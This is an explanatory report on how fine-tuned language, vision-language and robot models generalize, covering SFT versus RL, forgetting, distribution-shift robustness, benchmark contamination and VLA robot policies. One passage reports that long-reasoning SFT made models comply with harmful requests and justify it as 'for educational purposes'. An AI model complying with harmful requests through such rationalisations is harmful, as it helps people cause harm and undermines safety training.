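Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model.

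One task was a card game in which the model has to reach 24 using four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in testing. The prompt always stated the current rule. Further tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. Both methods used equal computation and started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. The table gives success rates on the changed tasks, except in the rows with new direction words, which give accuracy per step. All figures are percentages.

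| Changed task | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation by text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation by images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation by images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

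RL's advantage depended on how much SFT came first. Without any, the model's outputs were rambling and RL made no progress, and after too much, RL could not undo the damage. RL also depended on a checking program that let the model revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, RL added 6 points under the new rule when the model had ten attempts, but only half a point when it had one.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the failure of SFT to the training prompts. They repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the four moves renamed at test time. After SFT, success under new instructions fell almost to zero. They then built a "fake" test that displayed the new instructions but scored answers by the old ones, and in most cases the models did nearly as well as on the original task. The models could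 still play but were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training.

New instructions lie outside the fine-tuning data, so by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, pretraining should help models follow them. The models did follow new instructions early in SFT, but stopped as training continued. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in every training example, the models kept following new instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat RL. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that imitation can match RL on its own. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap in vision-language models.

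### How far training moves the model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of accuracy on unrelated older tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning (RL) caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

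Their explanation rests on how far training moves the model's answers. If π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The change in the model's output distribution during further training, averaged over the new task's prompts, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor.

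RL moves a model less because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a task accepts any even digit for a picture of a 4, and the model starts with a probability of 0.6 on "4", 0.2 on "8" and 0.2 on odd digits. Rewarding every correct answer leads to 0.75 on "4" and 0.25 on "8", which removes the errors and keeps the ratio between the correct answers. Imitating a teacher who always writes "8" moves all the probability to "8". The divergence of the new answers from the old, KL(π‖π₀), is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The best predictor of forgetting was the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), but KL(π‖π₀) predicted it almost as well in the image experiment.

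They also tested the explanation directly. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. On the science questions, a method that only imitated the model's own correct answers behaved like RL, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT. The difference came from training on the model's own output, known as on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found more forgetting under SFT across several models and tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a hybrid from later work by Shenfeld's group, in which a teacher that has seen a demonstration corrects the model's own attempts without a reward.

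More recent experiments have weakened the case for on-policy data. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that when one model learns from another's outputs, forgetting depends mostly on the learning rate, and on-policy data has no consistent benefit. Because this experiment used distillation and not RL, it challenges the proposed cause more than the original comparison. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that staying close to the old model on the new task protects an old task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. A small divergence from the old model on ordinary prompts therefore gives little assurance that its behavior is preserved on very different ones.

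Some apparent failures of SFT may be due to stopping training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved little at other subjects and followed instructions less well. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, and it followed instructions better than before. Weaker models gained less, and training on a set of lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%.

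The same training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They would justify complying in their written reasoning, for instance by concluding that the request was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the training data, so the habit of reasoning at length seems to have carried over to harmful requests as well as to science. However, these models had not yet gone through instruction tuning, and the result doesn't measure how well deliberate safety training would have held up.

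## Do large language models show the same pattern?

Language models showed much the same pattern as CLIP in the tests where researchers could measure effective robustness. Broad pretraining reduced the loss under distribution shift, and fine-tuning on a single dataset removed much of that advantage. But the best of these tests date from 2020 to 2022, and the measure is now hard to apply because almost any test question may resemble something in a model's training data.

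### Early tests on reviews and reading

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 models on seven language datasets. Some were pretrained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Others were older designs, such as the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. To get natural shifts, the team trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained models on critics' short film reviews and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers.

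On a task of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% under the shift, while the score of RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, rose slightly. BERT, a slightly older transformer, was trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on new telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

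These comparisons don't adjust for ordinary accuracy. But on one set of film reviews, the models had similar accuracy on familiar text and differed mainly on shifted text, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the whole difference. Making the same transformer larger did not reduce its loss of accuracy on shifted text. RoBERTa did better than the large BERT, and one of the main differences between them is RoBERTa's larger pretraining dataset. The amount of text can't be the only cause, because the word vectors in some of the fragile older models came from about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) reports an exception to the advantage, in which pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the dataset was noisy.

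### Effective robustness in question answering

The closest counterpart to ImageNet in these studies is SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. Its usual score, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of words in the model's answer that are correct, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model included. If the correct answer is "seventh of nine" and the model answers "seventh", P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 50%.

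Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on new passages and tested over 100 models. Scores hardly changed on new Wikipedia passages, so years of competition had not overfitted the models to the original test questions. Scores fell on passages from other sources. The table gives the average losses in F1 points, and the slope and fit of the line relating models' new scores to their original ones.

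| New passages | Models' loss | People's loss | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The human participants were the researchers themselves, who had practised on 500 SQuAD questions, so they are a stronger comparison than ordinary readers. Their scores fell only slightly, which indicates that the new questions were not much harder in themselves. As with ImageNet, a model's score on the original test largely predicted its score on the new one.

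Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, then looked for models above the line, using the trend among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD as their baseline. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including medical articles, film plots and English exams from China. Network design, model size and two training methods meant to improve effective robustness all had little effect on it.

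The models well above the line were those that had not been fine-tuned. They were used either zero-shot or with in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples and the weights don't change. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When the team fine-tuned GPT-style models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell, much as effective robustness falls when CLIP learns from more ImageNet photographs.

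As with CLIP's early scores, the choice of reference may account for part of this advantage, because only the fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues did not use a second reference test set. Fine-tuning may also teach a model how long SQuAD's answers usually are, which raises F1 without improving its understanding of the passages. On a set of quiz-show questions paired with search results, however, all but the largest zero-shot and in-context models were less robust than fine-tuned ones.

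In 2023, Yuan and colleagues asked whether the usual test sets were real shifts, and built a harder collection called BOSS. It has five tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting toxic language, each with one familiar dataset and three shifted ones, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that scores on the familiar and shifted sets still rose together.

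### Why the measure is hard to apply now

For a current language model, researchers have trouble finding a test set that resembles its training data, a useful baseline, or a shifted test set that is certain to be new to the model. No test set represents web text the way ImageNet's test photographs represent its training photographs. Models trained from scratch on one task, which used to serve as the baseline, are now far too weak for a useful comparison.

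Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a test is new to the model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two shifted datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

Training also has several stages, and a test that is missing from one stage's data may be in another's. Olmo 3, whose developers did publish their data, went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Its developers reported results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but at least 49.5% of the test puzzles were in the reinforcement learning data, word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

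### Semantic duplicates

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found those copies while looking for semantic duplicates, which are harder to detect. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares a test item's underlying method or logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording is completely different. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes an exercise to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this with different variable names and a different way of working through the list. Soft contamination means training on such items. It resembles domain contamination in image data, except that the shared element is the problem rather than the style.

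The search for semantic duplicates had three steps:

1. The team computed vectors for all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. For each test item, they took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, choosing from the 0.1% of items with the most similar vectors.
3. A language model judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked those it accepted.

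They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP figure is secure because about 40% of the similar candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure depends more on the judges' accuracy. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per problem, even rare mistakes could give many problems a false match. But the figure could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

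Standard filters removed few of these duplicates because they look for shared text, such as a run of 13 words or 50 characters. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and no filter removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Together, the five filters tried on CodeForces removed 10.9%, and the seven tried on MBPP removed 0.6%.

### What practice on duplicates does

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or artificial duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, along with worked reasoning from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, they used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems written as stories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

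| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Practised half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
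| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model's score rose as much on the held-out half as on the practised half, so it must have become better at MuSR's type of problem rather than mainly memorizing answers. Training on non-duplicate items with similar vectors barely helped. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

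The evidence that these gains stay within the benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's related benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test might have been too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, but its related benchmark was a set of science questions. The closest match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which both consist of programming exercises. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised HumanEval accuracy by almost 12 points, so in that case the gains did carry over to another benchmark.

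Another experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The team estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. So they built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items, and compared it with a clean set of the same size. After ten passes, accuracy on the other 125 items was higher than with clean data by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because the accuracy of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

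The rate is less realistic for MuSR than for MBPP. MBPP includes everyday programming tasks such as flattening a list, but the team found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so MuSR's true rate there may be close to zero. All three models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The half-benchmark experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and training the whole network could have a different effect. The study gives good reason to suspect that practice on similar problems inflates benchmark scores, but it doesn't show by how much for the largest models.

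### Memorized answers or learned skills?

Training on exact copies of a test can raise a model's scores without teaching it anything useful. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on data that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Scores jumped towards the maximum at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters and couldn't solve such problems to begin with. A more capable model may learn a method from the same copies.

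Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a way to correct for memorized answers. A developer deliberately adds some test items to the training data and uses them to learn how a memorized item can be recognized from the model's outputs. For each item on the full test, this gives a probability p that the item was in the training data. A second model estimates the probability c that the answer would have been right anyway. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item contributes

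p · c + (1 − p) · y

to the corrected score. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, a right answer counts as 0.37 instead of 1. As few as ten added items were enough to calibrate the estimate of p.

This method would not remove the gains on held-out items that Spiesberger and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues count any improvement on items outside the training data as generalization, while Spiesberger and colleagues count it as inflation if scores on related benchmarks don't also improve. They disagree about what a score should predict. A model with plenty of practice on Python exercises is useful to a company that needs them solved, but its score on those exercises would mislead someone who wants to know how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

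### Results that no training set contained

New mathematical results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. If nobody has solved a problem, the training data can't contain the solution, even in paraphrase. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

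The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of larger tables, but VP ≠ VNP implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent comparably fast. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

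Many of the tools used to prove the new theorem already existed. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of an existing theory to split the problem into two cases, and handles one of them by diagonalization, a technique he had surveyed in 2000. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" and notes that the two companies' proofs look similar. Finding a new combination of known methods resembles the compositional generalization that CLIP shows with familiar objects, but is much harder.

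Recombination may not describe every case. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told him the proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code". Models can evidently go well beyond the solutions they trained on, at least in a field where they have probably had a lot of practice.

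We can infer much less about reliability from these results. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and it doesn't imply a low success rate on ordinary work. But developers could discard the failures, and a program could check many of the successes. Quality was uneven where nothing checked the output. Moshkovitz described the unique games paper as almost unreadable without AI help and said its citations were often irrelevant.

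### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and solved every group at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%. The best models therefore had the abilities the questions required but did not apply them reliably.

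Accuracy on a single try doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time. Suppose one model always fails on the same 3% of questions, and another has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question. Both average 97% on a single try. If a question counts only when all four tries are right, the first still scores 97%, but the second scores about 89% (0.97⁴). Effective robustness is also based on average accuracy, so it would not distinguish them.

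The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a new question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. However, some of the topics came from failures that people had shared online, so developers may already have trained models on similar questions. The new wording rules out exact copies in the training data, but the data could still contain questions with the same meaning.

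Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Models also repeat some visual errors across attempts. One sample question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. They would, but three leading models answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.

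Asking again would not expose such an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar problem with text. In its tests, 38 models answered graduate economics problems five times each. Adding a misleading detail lowered average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, but the models' answers were as consistent across the five rounds as they were without it, so consistency did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

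## Do robot policies built on pretrained models generalize to new conditions?

Robot policies built on pretrained models can now do familiar chores in homes that were not in their training data, though not reliably. Many still fail after a change as small as moving the camera. A policy is the part of a system that chooses actions based on what the system observes. Robots are a harder test of broad pretraining than image classifiers or language models, because the web has many pictures of towels but almost no records of the motor commands for folding one.

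### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and it outputs movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a typical one from the company Physical Intelligence. The recipe has four steps:

1. The developers start from a vision-language model pretrained on web images and text.
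2. They record demonstrations of a robot performing tasks, saving the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands at each moment.
3. They train the model to imitate the demonstrations, by making the recorded commands as probable as possible.
4. At run time, the model predicts a short series of commands, the robot carries them out, and the model predicts the next series from the new images.

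In symbols, the third step raises the average of

ln π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

where o_t is what the cameras and joint sensors register at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and the a's are the demonstration's next commands.

A model can output commands as a string of tokens, the same way it outputs words. Developers can instead attach a smaller network called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth movement. π0.5 learned with tokens first and gained an action expert in a second stage of training. It also breaks long tasks into subtasks. When told to clean a kitchen, it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then predicts the movements for it.

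### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistake changes what its cameras show next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the gripper knocks over a cup, the scene may look unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. A policy can therefore create its own distribution shift, even in a room where it was trained.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations that the demonstrations cover. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step t spoils all T − t + 1 remaining steps of a task with T steps. Adding this up over every possible t, the expected number of bad steps is at most

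ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If ε is 1%, the limit is 0.55 bad steps in a 10-step task and 2.1 in a 20-step task. A classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 mistakes on 10 images and 0.2 on 20. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the robot's limit, while the classifier's average only doubles. Real tasks are much longer. π0.5 sends 50 commands a second, or 6,000 in a two-minute chore, although it makes fewer separate decisions because it predicts several commands at a time.

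The limit grows with the square of the task's length because it assumes the policy never recovers from a mistake. If the policy always recovered within three steps, the limit for 20 steps would be 3 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.6, and would grow only in proportion to the length. This is why demonstrations that include slips and recoveries are useful. It is also why ordinary test accuracy is less informative for a robot than for a classifier, since accuracy on the demonstrator's own situations measures ε but doesn't measure recovery.

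### Training in more homes

RT-2, which Google DeepMind built in 2023 by fine-tuning vision-language models to output robot commands as text, was an early sign that pretraining on web data could make robots more robust. It did about as well as its predecessor, RT-1, on tasks from its robot data, but with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. This pattern is consistent with high effective robustness, but RT-2 was also a far larger network, so web pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

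Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that had supplied no training data. The model was trained on about 400 hours of data from wheeled, two-armed robots in around 100 other homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. They gave it chores like putting dishes in the sink and scored it by the share of steps it completed. It did consistently well on chores that took about two to five minutes.

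To measure the effect of the number of homes, they trained separate models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Every model saw the same number of distinct examples. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the model with 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. Being in a new home therefore hurt its performance little, and most of its remaining failures probably had other causes.

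The model performed much worse without the other sources of data, whether the team trained it on the 104 locations or on the test homes themselves. Leaving out the data from other robots also clearly hurt performance. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the model became much worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data. This is similar to the findings for CLIP, where each data source helped with the shifts it resembled. The experiment doesn't show how a policy would perform without any web pretraining, because every version started from a pretrained vision-language model.

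In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simpler policies that each learned one task. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, while more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in an afternoon for policies on two tasks to reach about 90% success in new environments. So a policy for a narrow task can generalize well without an enormous dataset if its training data covers varied environments and objects.

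### Unseen homes and tasks in 2026

The largest recent test in unseen homes comes from the robot maker Figure. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model without any new training. The humanoid robot had to put away toys, make a bed and fold towels. 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (all 13 to 15 toys, for example) without a safety intervention.

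According to 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), compared with 9% for a version without pretraining. Figure kept the architecture, training settings and task data the same, so the comparison is good evidence that pretraining caused the gain. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour, rather than on web images and text. The previous Helix model had started from a vision-language model.

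Only the homes and objects were new, since the model had already trained on the three chores in other places. The reported results also include no comparison of the two versions in familiar homes, and a policy that succeeds 9% of the time in a new home may also be bad at making beds in familiar ones. In this report's terms, relative robustness is 47 points and effective robustness is unknown.

Physical Intelligence has made more progress on new tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters that folded a T-shirt using a robot, although its training data included no laundry data from that robot. It did as well as expert human operators who were steering the robot for the first time. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance new to it, while a person gave step-by-step instructions. The team could then fine-tune a copy of the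 model on those instructions to plan the steps itself. The coached version is a fair demonstration that the model can combine known movements in a new order, but a person had worked out the order.

To help the robot recover from mistakes, π0.7's developers trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations. Imitating this mixture directly would teach the model to average good and bad behavior, so they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any segments containing mistakes. At run time, they prompt the model for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

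极客公园 (GeekPark) reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, can attempt a task after a single demonstration, with no change to its weights. A person performs the task for 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the model then attempts it from new starting positions. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. In another test, researchers trained the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. These improvisations are impressive, but without success rates we can't tell how often the model improvises well.

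Most customers will still fine-tune the pretrained model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, launched in October, that lets developers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest models to each application. Whether a deployed robot is robust therefore depends on how much of the pretrained model's robustness remains after fine-tuning.

### Small changes that defeat a policy

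Tests that change one thing at a time give much less favourable results. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Policies are usually fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations and then tested in nearly the same scenes, where many succeed over 90% of the time. The team altered seven aspects of the scenes and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them.

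| Change | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera position | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 | 85.8 |
| Background | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 | 77.1 |

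π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, falls from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moves and to 6.6% when the arm starts somewhere else. Ordinary success hardly predicts these losses. π0, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are within three points of each other on the unaltered scenes, but range from 4% to 60% with a moved camera. π0-FAST has the lowest ordinary score of the four and the highest score with a moved camera. Even the ranking changes from one alteration to the next. Nobody could fit a useful baseline for effective robustness to these results.

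Some of the differences come from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, which stays in place when the main camera is moved. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. The wrist camera also explains much of the apparent robustness to lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

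The layout results suggest that policies had memorized target positions. Adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly for several models, while moving the target lowered it sharply. A policy that has learned to reach for a particular spot will ignore clutter elsewhere on the table but miss a target that has moved.

These shifts are synthetic, and the simulator could exaggerate them. A test on a real robot by Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026), in *TBD-VLA*, suggests that it doesn't exaggerate them much. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks (putting toys in a basket, loading a toaster, and moving liquid with a dropper). In the better of two set-ups, the model succeeded in 83% of attempts under the training conditions, 60% with a new background and lighting, 32% with reworded instructions and 25% with a different main camera. With the new camera, all the successes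 were on the basket task, and the robot failed all 40 attempts at the other two tasks. The same model had coped with unfamiliar homes, but in that case it had trained on data from around 100 homes.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus lowered success rates less than almost any other change, but not because the models understood language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

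In these scenes, the image alone is usually enough to identify the task, so a policy can ignore the words without doing worse in training. The language models that Lin, Sang and colleagues trained on card games did something similar when their instructions never varied. Swapping the target can distinguish a policy that understands paraphrases from one that ignores language, but an average score on reworded instructions can't.

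*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms the failure with results on LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the positions of objects or names a different target. π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, never succeeded at either. π0.5 had an average success rate of 11%, and almost all its successes came when the objects had moved but the instruction was familiar.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *LA4VLA*. They trained a policy on short movements such as "lower the object", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the picture. The arm moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the matching picture, 63% with no picture, and 35% with a picture from a recording of the opposite movement. Random choice would give 50%. In the last case, the arm moved against the instruction more often than with it, so the picture did more than confuse the policy.

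### What pretraining on robot data adds

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a policy with and without robot pretraining. They built both versions of their model, TBD-VLA, from the same pretrained vision-language model and fine-tuned both on LIBERO in the same way. Before fine-tuning, they also trained one version on 160,268 recordings from five kinds of robot. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in percent, with differences in percentage points.

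| Change | Without robot pretraining | With robot pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 29.4 | 87.8 | +58.4 |
| Image noise | 61.7 | 89.9 | +28.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 52.1 | 77.4 | +25.2 |
| Lighting | 89.4 | 95.8 | +6.4 |
| Object layout | 79.0 | 84.4 | +5.4 |
| Background | 88.8 | 88.8 | −0.1 |
| Arm's starting position | 62.9 | 60.4 | −2.5 |

Web pretraining alone left the policy very sensitive to the camera's position, even though web photographs show objects from many angles. Adding recordings from many laboratories, each with its own camera placement, removed most of that sensitivity but did not make the policy less sensitive to the arm's starting position. Moving the camera changes the policy's input images but not the movements the arm has to make, while a new starting position requires different movements. Pretraining may have made the policy's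 perception more flexible but not its control.

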